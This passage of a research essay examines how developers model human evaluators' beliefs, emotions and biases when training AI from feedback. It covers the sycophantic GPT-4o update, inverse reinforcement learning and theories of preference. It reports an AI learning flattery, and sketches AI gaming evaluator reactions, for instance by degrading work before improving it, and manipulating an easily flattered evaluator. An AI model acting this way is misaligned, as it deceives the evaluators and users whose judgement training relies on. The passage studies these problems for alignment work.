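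The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

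The case shows that users can approve of behaviour the developer does not want, and that a test based on approval will not reveal the problem. It is weaker evidence about emotion, because OpenAI did not report measuring how users felt. People may like an answer that agrees with them because it is pleasant or because it convinces them they were right, and a model of beliefs would already cover the second explanation. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell from its account how much of the shift came from the ratings.

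### Emotion as a signal

People often work out what someone wants from how she reacts. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) reviews how people understand each other's feelings, including how they reason from emotions to other mental states. To infer what an evaluator wants from her reactions, a developer needs a model of how values and beliefs produce emotions.

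Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, built a detailed emotion model for a game on the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model predicts what people think a player will feel when the choices are revealed.

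The model first infers what the player values and expects from the choice to split or steal. This is the method that Baker and colleagues used for the student looking for lunch, but with values that include fairness:

utility = a × money − b × (amount ahead of the other player) − c × (amount behind the other player)

The full version puts these amounts on a roughly logarithmic scale and averages over what the other player might do. It also includes reputation, meaning what the player wants the audience to infer about a, b and c.

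Next, the model calculates *appraisals*, which measure how good the outcome was given what the player wanted, how far it differed from what the player expected, and how much better or worse it would have been if either player had chosen differently. Finally, the model uses the appraisals to predict the strength of 20 emotions, such as envy, guilt and relief. Houlihan and colleagues estimated this last step from the predictions of 554 people. In their estimates, envy depends partly on how much a player minds being behind. Observers thought that a software engineer would mind this more than a city councillor would, so the model predicted more envy for the engineer if he split and the other player stole.

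They then tested the model on predictions by another 1,512 people about 20 players, each with a photograph and a one-line description. Agreement of 1 would be perfect:

| Model | Agreement on the emotions predicted | Agreement on how a particular player differs from players in general |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Ignores what the player's choice reveals | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Considers only money | 0.66 | 0.12 |

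The right-hand column matters more for an evaluator model because the developer wants to know what a particular evaluator values rather than how people react on average. The simpler models perform very poorly there. The full model does only moderately well, but the observers also disagreed about how to adjust their predictions for each player.

Observers expected a player who split and took half to feel about as much joy as one who stole and took twice as much. This suggests that observers consider fairness, but it does not show that players feel that way. Houlihan and colleagues modelled the observers' predictions and did not compare them with the players' real emotions.

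In principle, a developer could run such a model backwards. Suppose the evaluator learns that report A, which she thought had a 50 per cent chance of being correct, is correct. Its value to her rises from 3 to 5. The gain is the weight of correctness multiplied by the part she had not expected:

4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2

If the developer could measure her pleasure as 2 on this scale and knew her confidence, they could calculate the weight. Without knowing her confidence, they couldn't rule out a weight of 8 and a confidence of 0.75, since 8 × 0.25 is also 2. Her surprise would help distinguish these explanations, because it depends on what she expected and not on how much she cared. Houlihan and colleagues mention an earlier model of this kind of inference, in which people infer that someone who smiles at an outcome probably wanted it, and that someone whose eyes open wide probably did not expect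 it.

Measuring the feeling is the hard part, because a smile can express satisfaction, amusement or frustration, and it may come before or after the event it relates to. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained a neural network to predict rewards directly from facial movements, without naming emotions. The researchers filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi, which earned 6 for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. They didn't ask the viewers to teach the taxi or to react. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so the researchers knew which outcomes the viewers wanted.

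Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the recordings with the objects disguised and ranked the three types of object by how much the viewer seemed to like them. On average they put about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best got 78 per cent right and was the only one who did clearly better than chance.

The network also beat chance on recordings it had not seen. When it guided taxis live from the faces of ten new people, nine of the ten taxis earned more than a taxi driving at random. In seven sessions, the ranking of the objects that was most probable at the end was one that leads to the best driving. Cui and colleagues then applied a modified version of the network to people watching a robot sort rubbish. Averaged over viewers, its ranking of the robot's eight attempts correlated with the true ranking at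 0.70 (p = 0.034).

These results show that faces carry some information about what people want, and that part of this information transfers to another task. It is less clear whether it would help with real evaluators. The viewers sat in an isolated room with nothing else to watch, and their wishes were simple because the researchers had created them with payments. An evaluator reading a long report may frown because she is concentrating, not because she dislikes what she reads.

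Cui and colleagues also note that they did not model changing expectations, and Houlihan's model suggests why this matters. A viewer who expects good driving may stop smiling at each passenger, and a system that treats her face as a direct measure of reward would conclude that she no longer cares about passengers. Recording faces also raises problems of consent, and people who know that an AI is watching may fake their reactions to steer it.

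*An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability* (Sennesh and Ramstead, 2025) sorts most computational work on affect into two kinds. One applies theories of emotion to tasks that involve inferring other people's mental states. It includes the *Golden Balls* model and a 2024 paper, partly by the same team, about planning how to change someone's emotions. The other studies how AI models represent emotion. Neither kind is mainly about inferring an evaluator's values from her feelings, so the evidence that developers could do this in practice still comes largely from small experiments like the one with the taxi.

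### Emotion as the process of evaluation

On the remaining view, the weights in the formula summarize something that feelings do. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, starts from the difference between reward and value in reinforcement learning. Reward is good in itself, and the value of a situation is the reward one can expect to reach from it. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that people have come to associate with reward, and that the brain stores this association at least partly as affect. For someone who values honesty, the concept of honesty would then feel good.

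This view would explain why values change with circumstances. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they are short of salt they start to want it even before tasting it again. Someone walking alone at night may suddenly find a familiar route unpleasant. Feelings also spread between related ideas. For example, a person attacked in a street may come to dread the places that lead to it. Reinforcement learning similarly passes value backwards from an outcome to the situations that precede it.

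Affect also predicts some judgements. In an American survey that Sotala cites, people's feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, even after accounting for their general worldview. But people may feel bad about nuclear power because they have already judged it dangerous, so the survey does not show that the feeling comes before the judgement.

An AI built on this definition would learn what a person experiences as rewarding, map how she feels about different concepts, and use the map to predict how she would judge new situations. Sotala thinks this would help where a list of preferences gives no guidance. For example, American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress and the courts dropped this rule, presumably because doing so harmed landowners little and made air travel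 possible. A model that recorded only the old preference, without the reasons behind it, could not have predicted the change.

Sotala acknowledges that the framework makes no new testable predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their own higher aims. It would also not have predicted that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian moral judgements, which are based on the total good done. Another difficulty is that wanting and liking use different brain processes, so a person can crave something without enjoying it. Sotala gives priority to liking, but calls this a conjecture. The difference could matter a great deal in the compliment example, since flattery may keep a user coming back to a chatbot whose answers she does not much enjoy.

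Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, defends a related claim but does not equate evaluation with emotion. Haas argues that the mind constantly rates things as better or worse, mostly without the person's awareness, and that these ratings guide what she perceives, remembers and chooses. This *valuation* depends on her goals and the context, so coffee is valuable to someone who wants to wake up but not to someone who wants to sleep.

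Some evidence comes from experiments that show a different picture to each eye. People see the pictures alternate and tend to see the one associated with a reward first or for longer. If Haas is right about this, evaluator models have a problem that goes beyond emotion. The formula multiplies weights by believed features as if the two were independent, but what the evaluator values may already have influenced which features she noticed.

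Haas tries to separate valuation from emotion by looking at psychopathy. If psychopathy is a disorder of valuation, psychopaths should be bad at choosing between gambles, and some studies have found that they are. If it is a disorder of empathy, there is no particular reason to expect this. The findings are suggestive, but a supporter of the emotional account could reply that fear of losing also guides choices between gambles. Haas does not claim that all mental processes rest on valuation, because no amount of evidence could establish it. The claim that valuation is widespread is enough to make the process view plausible, but a developer cannot work out from it how to calculate a judgement.

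The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, a report on a talk by Haas, suggests that if people's moral judgements rest on assigning value, AI systems that learn from reward might be able to learn morality in a similar way. That depends on what serves as reward in humans, which is still an open question. de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks in *Evidentialism about Reward* whether anything in humans corresponds to reward at all.

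Sennesh and Ramstead offer the most mathematical version of the process view. *Taxis* is movement towards or away from something, such as a bacterium swimming towards food. They suggest that animals first evolved good and bad feelings to steer this movement, and that brains later used the same method to steer the state of the body. The signal that does the steering is

signal = rate of change of log(concentration)

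Because of the logarithm, only proportional changes in concentration matter. An animal gets the same signal when the food concentration around it doubles from 1 to 2 as when it doubles from 10 to 20 in the same time. The signal is strongest when the animal moves straight towards the food, zero when it moves at right angles, and negative when it moves away. In their account, this signal is the pleasant or unpleasant side of feeling, and it also depends on what the body currently needs.

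Sennesh and Ramstead based the model on a roundworm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and have not tested it on human evaluators. They chose the worm partly because it does not learn to link cues over time, so its movements reflect what it senses now rather than what it predicts. There is evidence that its sensory neurons respond to proportional changes. Sennesh and Ramstead accept that a human version would have to add this kind of learning, many more dimensions of feeling, and the ability to think about other minds.

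If human ratings followed this formula, they would measure improvement rather than quality. Suppose an assistant lowers the quality of a piece of work from 1 to 0.5, then raises it to 2. The final step earns log 4, or about 1.39, while going straight from 1 to 2 earns only 0.69. An AI that learned only from the evaluator's reaction to the last step would do better by spoiling the work first. Adding up her reactions to both steps removes this advantage, because the first step loses 0.69 and brings the total back to 0.69. This is a reason to collect reactions over a whole task, although the prediction still needs testing on people.

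Armstrong and Mindermann showed that developers cannot infer people's values from behaviour without a further assumption. Sennesh and Ramstead hope that knowing how feelings arise in the body could supply it. That knowledge could rule out some explanations of what a person does, but a developer would still have to assume that feeling better is what the person values, and people sometimes want to hear a truth that upsets them. Sennesh and Ramstead's stronger conclusion, that an aligned AI must represent people's feelings, goes well beyond what a model of a worm can support.

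### Choosing what to build

This evidence doesn't justify adding a full theory of emotion to every evaluator model. When evaluators make comparisons, a developer can usually leave general mood out of the model and spread each type of item over different sessions and times of day. The case for a separate term is much stronger when the AI's responses can evoke a feeling, such as through praise, warmth or apology, because the AI can learn to exploit that feeling during training. The developer can estimate the term by randomly choosing which responses include the praise, warmth or apology and which have it removed.

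Two easy follow-up tests would help clarify what the term represents. The developer can ask the evaluator to compare the same reports again a few days later, when her first reaction has faded. The developer can also tell another group of evaluators beforehand that the assistant adds a compliment to every report, whatever the question. If the effect disappears in that group, it probably depended on taking the compliment as sincere. If it persists, evaluators may simply enjoy a friendly tone. These tests do not establish whether either kind of pleasure should count as grounds for evaluation.

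Facial reactions and other signs of emotion are more useful as a supplement to the evaluator's choices than as a replacement for them. A developer who wants to use these signs should first check them on tasks where the evaluator's wishes are known. Cui and colleagues did this by tying the evaluator's pay to the result, so they knew which results she wanted.

To find out whether emotion changes the weights themselves, the developer can repeat some comparisons with the evaluator in different states, for example calm one day and frustrated after a difficult task on another. The pairs should contain no flattery or other emotional trigger. Suppose two reports are equally correct and one is a point clearer. If she picks the clearer one 73 per cent of the time when calm and 88 per cent when frustrated, her weight on clarity has risen from 1 to 2. An added term for emotion cannot represent this,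 because her frustration has no more to do with one report than with the other. The developer then needs separate weights for each state, and enough comparisons in each to estimate them.

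## Choosing how many mental states to include

Leaving out beliefs made the evaluator seem to dislike correctness, and leaving out emotion made her seem to care about it too much. Including every state that could affect a judgement might avoid such errors, but each added state also gives the model another way to explain the same answers, and the answers may not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

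### Three explanations of the same choices

When report B opened with a compliment, the evaluator picked report A only 2.7 per cent of the time, which the logistic rule converts into a gap in value (the log-odds) of −3.6. The developer could explain this gap because they knew how confident she was in each report and had tested the compliment. Suppose they have done neither, and know only that clarity is worth 1 to her. B is one point clearer, which accounts for −1 of the gap. The rest has to satisfy

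weight of correctness × belief gap − effect of the compliment = −2.6

where the belief gap is her confidence in A minus her confidence in B. One equation cannot determine three unknowns. These are three of the many solutions:

| Explanation | Weight of correctness | Belief gap | Effect of the compliment | Chance she picks A once informed, with no compliment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The compliment swayed her | 4 | −0.4 | 1 | 95% |
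| She cares a great deal about correctness | 6.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 99.6% |
| She was certain that B was right and A was wrong | 2.6 | −1 | 0 | 83% |

All three fit her choices exactly, and would still fit after a thousand more comparisons of the same two reports. But they would produce different AIs. An AI trained on a weight of 2.6 would not give up three points of clarity for one point of correctness, a trade she would gladly make.

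A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would determine it. A developer can make the weight of correctness identifiable by asking the evaluator how confident she is and leaving the compliment out of the model. The estimated weight is then exactly 6.5, which is wrong. If the model includes the compliment, the data are consistent with the right weight but also with a range of wrong ones.

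The developer can separate the explanations by changing the conditions. Without the compliment, the evaluator picks A 7 per cent of the time if it had swayed her, and still 2.7 per cent otherwise. The last column shows the rates predicted under each explanation if the developer also tells her which report is correct. Making both changes requires fewer comparisons than only telling her the correct report. With the compliment left in, an informed evaluator would pick A 88 per cent of the time if compliments sway her and 83 per cent if she had merely been certain about B, and the developer would need about 400 comparisons to tell these rates apart. Without the compliment, the rates are 95 and 83 per cent, and about 60 comparisons are enough.

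### Why behaviour alone cannot select the right explanation

The theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann covers the extreme case, in which the developer is willing to consider any explanation at all. In their notation, a planner p turns a person's values R, which give a number to every action in every situation, into a policy π, which is what she does in each situation:

p(R) = π

Any set of values is compatible with any behaviour, because a model of how the person plans can produce that behaviour whatever values it is given. The potential harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the AI then does, the person might have values by which it falls short of the best possible behaviour by at least half as much as the worst possible behaviour would.

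Most of these planners are contrived, so it is natural to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the values. They then construct three absurd explanations:

- The person values nothing, and her planner produces π anyway.
- She values doing exactly what she does. Each action in π earns 1, every other action earns 0, and her planner takes whichever action earns most right now.
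- She hates doing exactly what she does, and her planner always takes the action she hates most.

A program for any explanation, including the sensible one, can generate the policy π by applying the planner to the values. A few more lines turn π into one of the absurd explanations, so the absurd ones are never much longer than the shortest explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it also has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how bad each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation would have to state how much of each offer was due to this bias, and why the bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds about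 it, which suggests that mistakes can't be identified from behaviour alone.

This is the weakest step, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Human behaviour is very complicated, so even a long explanation could be the shortest one that generates it. The argument may also prove too much. By the same reasoning, it seems physicists couldn't separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial state, because someone could always propose a "law" that lists everything that happens.

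Even if this objection is right, simplicity cannot rule out the sign-reversed explanation, which is about as short and reverses all the person's values. Either version works for predicting behaviour, but a developer needs the one with the correct values, because the AI will pursue those values without the planner that compensated for the reversal.

### Assumptions that get around the theorem

The developer has to add normative assumptions that behaviour does not supply, and some of these are easy to accept. If evaluators usually pick the report they think is better, the developer can rule out the sign-reversed explanation. If they also report their confidence more or less honestly, the belief gap is known.

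Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate how knowing the way a person reaches a decision can help identify her motives. Alice, playing against Bob, has such a strong hand that only one pair of cards could beat it, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. With one motive, she would assign every outcome of this hand exactly the opposite value that she would with the other. Someone who knew whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which motive she had.

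That is a reason to collect evidence about evaluators' beliefs as well as their choices. Such evidence is hard to interpret, though. A variable called "chance of winning" in a computer program presumably represents the chance of winning, but nobody can read such labels in Alice's brain. An easier test is to see what she does when she knows Bob's cards. This corresponds to telling the evaluator which report is correct.

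People routinely infer each other's motives and often agree on them, although the theorem applies to people too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. A developer could use these assumptions by accepting the explanations most people would accept. This seems reasonable for familiar situations, but few people have much experience of interpreting someone who is evaluating an AI. A study Armstrong and Mindermann cite also found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

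In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as they could. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This still allows the sign-reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the developer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person plans nearly perfectly.

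Their tests used 12 kinds of simulated people moving around grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half of them also acted with random noise. A neural network learned the planner. Shah and colleagues then calculated how much of the available reward an AI would earn if it planned perfectly for the inferred values:

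| How the method treated the planner | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumed noisy planning (the Boltzmann rule) | 80% |
| Learned it from tasks with known values | 90% |
| Learned it, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% |
| Learned it without that starting point | 3% |

The method in the last row predicted people's behaviour best. When the simulated person planned perfectly, it predicted 72 per cent of her moves in new grids with different walls, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from near-perfect planning. Its planner and its values were both wrong, but their errors cancelled out when the two were used together. A developer who selected the model with the best predictions would therefore have selected the one with useless values.

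Shah and colleagues doubt that learning the planner is practical yet, because neural networks plan less accurately than conventional algorithms. When people planned perfectly, a conventional planner recovered 98 per cent of the reward, while the learned planners recovered slightly under 90 per cent. The conventional planner also did better on every other kind of person who acted without noise, but it did much worse on most of the noisy ones and averaged only 72 per cent overall. Since real evaluators are noisy, these results favour learning the planner somewhat more than Shah and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

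### How much a wrong model matters

No evaluator model will be exactly right, so the developer needs to know how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that the distortion can be large. For any set of recorded behaviour in a task with continuous actions, such as steering, the paper constructs a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the developer's model assumes but whose values are very different from the inferred ones. It does this by changing how likely she is to take the exact actions in the data. A developer is very unlikely to encounter such a person in practice.

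They also proved a more encouraging result for better-behaved cases:

average squared error in the inferred weights ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

The model's error measures how far its probabilities are from the person's real ones. The constant c is larger when her choices depend more sharply on her values. As long as c is above zero, improving the model lowers the limit on the error in the inferred values. In the flattery example, c is zero because the developer can raise the weight of correctness and lower the effect of the compliment to match without changing the predicted choices. The formula then sets no limit on the error.

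Hong and colleagues tested this mostly on simulated people, but they also recorded ten real people landing a simulated spacecraft. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then inferred the position of the landing pad using models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurate the inferred position. This is good evidence that better models help, though the task had only one unknown number, so it didn't test whether the method can tell two unknowns apart.

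*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in a model are harmless. An error counts as harmless if the method still infers values that lead to the same best behaviour or, on a stricter standard, rank all possible behaviour in the same order. An error in the assumed amount of random noise is harmless even by the stricter standard. If the evaluator is noisier than the developer thinks, her inferred weights for correctness and clarity might be 2 and 0.5 instead of 4 and 1, but correctness still counts four times as much. This holds only if the noise is the same in every comparison. If a hurried evaluator is noisier on difficult comparisons, the inferred ratio can still be wrong.

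Other errors are much more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two sets of values on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all behaviour identically. It proves that if the developer is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about what she thinks her actions will lead to, the method cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred values and the real ones. At that distance, the two have little to do with each other.

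For example, suppose a person gives each step 0.91 times the weight of the one before, but the developer assumes 0.9. She does not care whether her route passes through a certain room. The developer's method could fit her indifference by assigning a value of 900 to entering the room and −1,000 to leaving it one step later, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. But with her actual weight of 0.91, these values make the visit worth −10. An AI that used them with the actual weight would avoid the room, even if going through it would let the AI fetch her something worth 5.

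A developer could prevent this by ruling out such enormous values. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible values might help, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the person's real values. Their result also concerns behaviour over several steps. An evaluator who compares two finished reports doesn't discount, though one who judges a short clip by what she expects to happen next may.

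Skalse and Abate object to the way Hong and colleagues measure errors, because weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close numerically but lead to opposite behaviour. They also object to the assumption that only one set of values fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. The two sets of theorems are still compatible, because Hong and colleagues describe what usually happens when the data determine the values, while Skalse and Abate describe what can happen when they don't. Improving a model is therefore usually worth the effort, but the developer should be most suspicious of values that the data don't determine.

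Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared right and wrong models by simulating people with several kinds of bias. Treating a biased person as merely noisy was sometimes worse than keeping the initial guess about her values. But assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or a slightly different kind of short-sightedness, was often much better than assuming noise.

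They also found that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one, if the developer models the bias correctly. In their driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged between two cars and stayed in lane, however much he valued speed. A short-sighted driver swung out to overtake if he valued speed highly enough, so his driving revealed his values. Random mistakes can help in the same way. An evaluator who never made any would pick report A every time, showing that she prefers it but not by how much.

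Each of these simulated people had one bias, and the developer knew which. The results justify including a rough term for a bias the developer has good evidence for, but not a term for every bias in the psychology literature.

### Two ways to keep the model small

Sometimes a developer suspects that a bias affected a judgement but has no good model of it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose to trust that judgement less. They multiply the gap in value by a number β before applying the logistic rule. When β is 1, this is the usual rule. When β is close to 0, the model expects the evaluator to answer almost at random, so her answer hardly affects training. Another AI estimates the probability D that the response she chose reflects a cognitive bias, and β follows from

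β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

θ is the value of D at which β drops to one half, and k determines how steep the drop is. For instance, with θ at 0.5 and k at 10, β is 0.98 when D is 0.1 and 0.02 when D is 0.9.

Horter and colleagues tried this on questions about 29 biases, each with a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated evaluators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with the adjustment answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly, up from 42.4 per cent before training. Models trained with the same β for every comparison got about 1.7 per cent right, whether β was 0.1 or 1. Skalse and Abate's result on noise explains why the value of β made no difference, since a constant β rescales all the values without changing their order.

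The method depends heavily on how accurately the AI detects each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the trained model improved on a fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For the four it recognised at close to chance, the improvement was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to tune k and θ and to correct the detector where it was consistently wrong, but many real judgements have no known answer. They also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, because an AI decides which of people's stated preferences to discount.

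In the flattery example, a low β would keep the developer from inferring a weight of 6.5, but only by ignoring the comparison. If the model includes a term for the compliment, the developer can infer the correct weight of 4 from the same comparison. Lowering β therefore makes most sense for biases that are easy to recognise but hard to measure.

Another option is a model with a few states that each have a clear meaning. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use one that psychologists developed to explain polite speech. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks what you thought of it. The appeal of each possible reply is

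a × how informative it is + b × how good it makes the listener feel + c × how well it projects the desired balance between honesty and kindness

People who want to be both informative and kind tend to reply indirectly, for example by saying that the cake was "not amazing". Besides a, b and c, the model needs only two numbers, one for the balance the speaker wants to project and one for random noise.

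The psychologists had told some people to be informative, some to be kind and some to be both, and the estimated weights on informativeness and kindness shifted accordingly. Murthy and colleagues gave language models the same instructions, and the weights estimated for them shifted in the same directions but further. These shifts support including a and b more strongly than a good fit would. No instruction targeted the wish to project a certain balance, so c has less support. Murthy and colleagues also tested the cognitive model on held-out answers, where its average error was about half that of randomly chosen weights, which are a weak baseline.

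The model describes speakers, so it would need adapting for evaluators. It could suit evaluators who give feedback in words, since someone who calls a report "not bad" may be softening a low opinion of it.

### Deciding whether to add a state

A developer can start with values, noise and beliefs about the reports' features, then consider other states one at a time. A state is worth adding if an experiment can change it without changing the others. The evaluator's reaction to a compliment meets this test, because the developer can remove the compliment and check that her confidence in the report stays the same. Her general irritability fails it, because anything that calms her down may also make her read more carefully. The developer should leave out irritability and other moods, and spread the items over several sessions.

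To test whether a mental state belongs in the model, the developer should collect new answers under conditions that change that state. If the model learned from uninformed evaluators reading flattering reports, for example, the developer should test it on informed evaluators reading plain ones. The usual test, predicting held-back answers, is not enough because all three explanations of the evaluator's choices would pass it equally well. Shah and colleagues' results show that testing on new items is not enough either. Before collecting the new answers, the developer should write down what the models with and without the added state predict. If the larger model does no better, the developer should remove the state.

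Some values will remain undetermined, and the developer should report them as ranges. Suppose the evaluator has stated her confidence in both reports, and the developer has not tested the compliment but assumes its effect is between 0 and 1. The weight of correctness is then between 4 and 6.5. An AI can safely give up three points of clarity for one point of correctness, because every weight in the range supports that. Whether it should give up five depends on the exact weight, so the AI should ask, or the developer should run the experiment. Lang and Forré's covering models make the developer less likely to leave out something the evaluator cares about, but they tend to widen these ranges.

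### What the extra data costs

Experiments on a few chosen states need fairly few comparisons. When an evaluator would otherwise be undecided, detecting an effect the size of the compliment's takes about 65 comparisons with the state and 65 without it. Testing three such states separately would take about 390 comparisons. If the effects add up, the developer can vary all three states at random in one experiment, and not many more than 130 comparisons may be enough, because each one counts towards all three estimates. Finding out whether one state changes the effect of another takes roughly four times as many.

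Learning the whole planner takes far more data. Shah and colleagues used 8,000 demonstrations, each in a different small grid, to learn how simulated people move around. The version of their method that relied on known values needed the simulated people's values for 7,000 of those grids. To get equivalent data from real evaluators, a developer would have to pay people to pursue assigned goals in thousands of tasks, then hope that they judge AI behaviour the same way when the goals are their own.

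Data on mental states is also more sensitive than a record of which report someone preferred. Recordings of faces can reveal illness or distress, and an evaluator who works for the developer may not feel free to refuse. The European Union's AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban could well cover paid evaluators.

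A developer can often avoid monitoring evaluators by varying the reports they read. Randomly removing compliments from the reports shows how much compliments sway evaluators on average, without recording how any particular evaluator felt. If the developer does need to ask evaluators about their beliefs, asking about a random sample of items is usually enough, and the developer can unlink the answers from names after fitting the model.

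Models of individual evaluators need the same protection as the raw data. A fitted weight can reveal that an evaluator is easily flattered, which she never disclosed and may not know herself. An AI with access to that weight could use it to manipulate her.

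## Deciding which states count as grounds for evaluation

Suppose the evaluator compares two more reports, C and D, knowing that both are correct. Report C has 1.5 points of clarity. Report D has only 1, but it opens with a compliment that is worth 1 to her. Correctness is still worth 4, and each point of clarity 1:

| Report | Value if her pleasure at the compliment counts | Value if it does not |
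|---|---|---|
| C | 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 | 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 |
| D | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

The evaluator picks report D 62 per cent of the time. If the developer removes the compliment, she picks report C 62 per cent of the time. A good evaluator model predicts both figures, but the developer cannot tell from it which report the AI should learn to write.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a choice reflects a bias or a value, so more data on her choices would not help. The developer needs a view about which mental states are grounds for evaluation. Philosophers have developed several such views, mostly while asking what makes a life go well for the person living it. The developer's question is broader because an AI's answers also affect other people.

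### Taking preferences as they are

D is better if we judge by the evaluator's actual preferences. The philosophical version of this view is the desire-fulfilment theory, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) traces the theory's rise partly to economics. Early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou used desires as an indirect measure of people's states of mind. Later welfare economists treated satisfying preferences as well-being itself.

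The theory is attractive mainly because it seems hard to benefit someone by giving her things that don't appeal to her. It also sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer who wants to train away a compliment she enjoys. That developer should have a reason that she could accept.

One objection is that people want things out of ignorance. In Heathwood's example, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Heathwood replies that eating the pie would be good for the man in itself but bad for him overall, because it would make him ill and so frustrate many of his other desires, such as the desire to go on a hike.

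A similar reply applies to the evaluator who chose report B because she wrongly thought it was correct. She wanted a correct report and did not get one. Correcting this kind of mistake does not change what she wants and only requires the developer to distinguish what she wants for its own sake from what she chooses as a means of getting it.

The reply does not help when her false belief is about the thing she enjoys. She may like the compliment because she thinks her question impressed the assistant, though the assistant opens every report that way.

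### Correcting preferences for false beliefs

Informed-preference theories count what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts. Henry Sidgwick formulated the idea without endorsing it, and Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton each developed a version. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that does not work against it. His actual preference is for that medicine, but his informed preference is for the one that would cure him.

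The theory leaves open what an informed person will want. According to Harsanyi, a drug addict who considers the facts carefully and decides to quit has a real preference for quitting, even if he keeps giving in to the drug. A dying patient may decide with equally good reason to stay on addictive painkillers. Freud, however, refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly.

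Harsanyi also considers pleasures that rest on false information. He holds that how much these count depends on the person's own informed preferences, and expects that they will usually count for less than other pleasures. That gives the developer a way to decide between C and D. Once the evaluator knows that the assistant compliments everyone, D is better only if the compliment is still worth more than 0.5 to her. If its value drops to 0.3, D is worth 5.3 and C is better, but if it drops only to 0.8, D is worth 5.8 and is better than C. The developer would get the new value from the test in which evaluators are warned about the compliments beforehand.

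David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that preferences make things good should want to correct them. People check the batteries in a watch because the watch can be wrong about the time. If its reading determined the time, there would be no reason to check them. Similarly, if the evaluator's preferences determine which report is good for her, it is unclear what they could be wrong about.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information makes a preference fit the option it is about. A careful tester who wants to find out which ice cream someone likes best has her cleanse her palate between flavours and makes sure she is equally hungry each time. If she tastes the first flavour with toothpaste still in her mouth, her reaction doesn't reliably show whether she likes it. The tester can correct for this without a view about which flavour is best.

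The comparison applies to moods as well as beliefs. A bad mood from a sleepless night is like the toothpaste because it changes how the report seems but has nothing to do with the report. The compliment is different because it is part of report D. Sobel's argument therefore supports telling the evaluator what the compliment is, but it doesn't support ignoring any pleasure she still feels once she knows.

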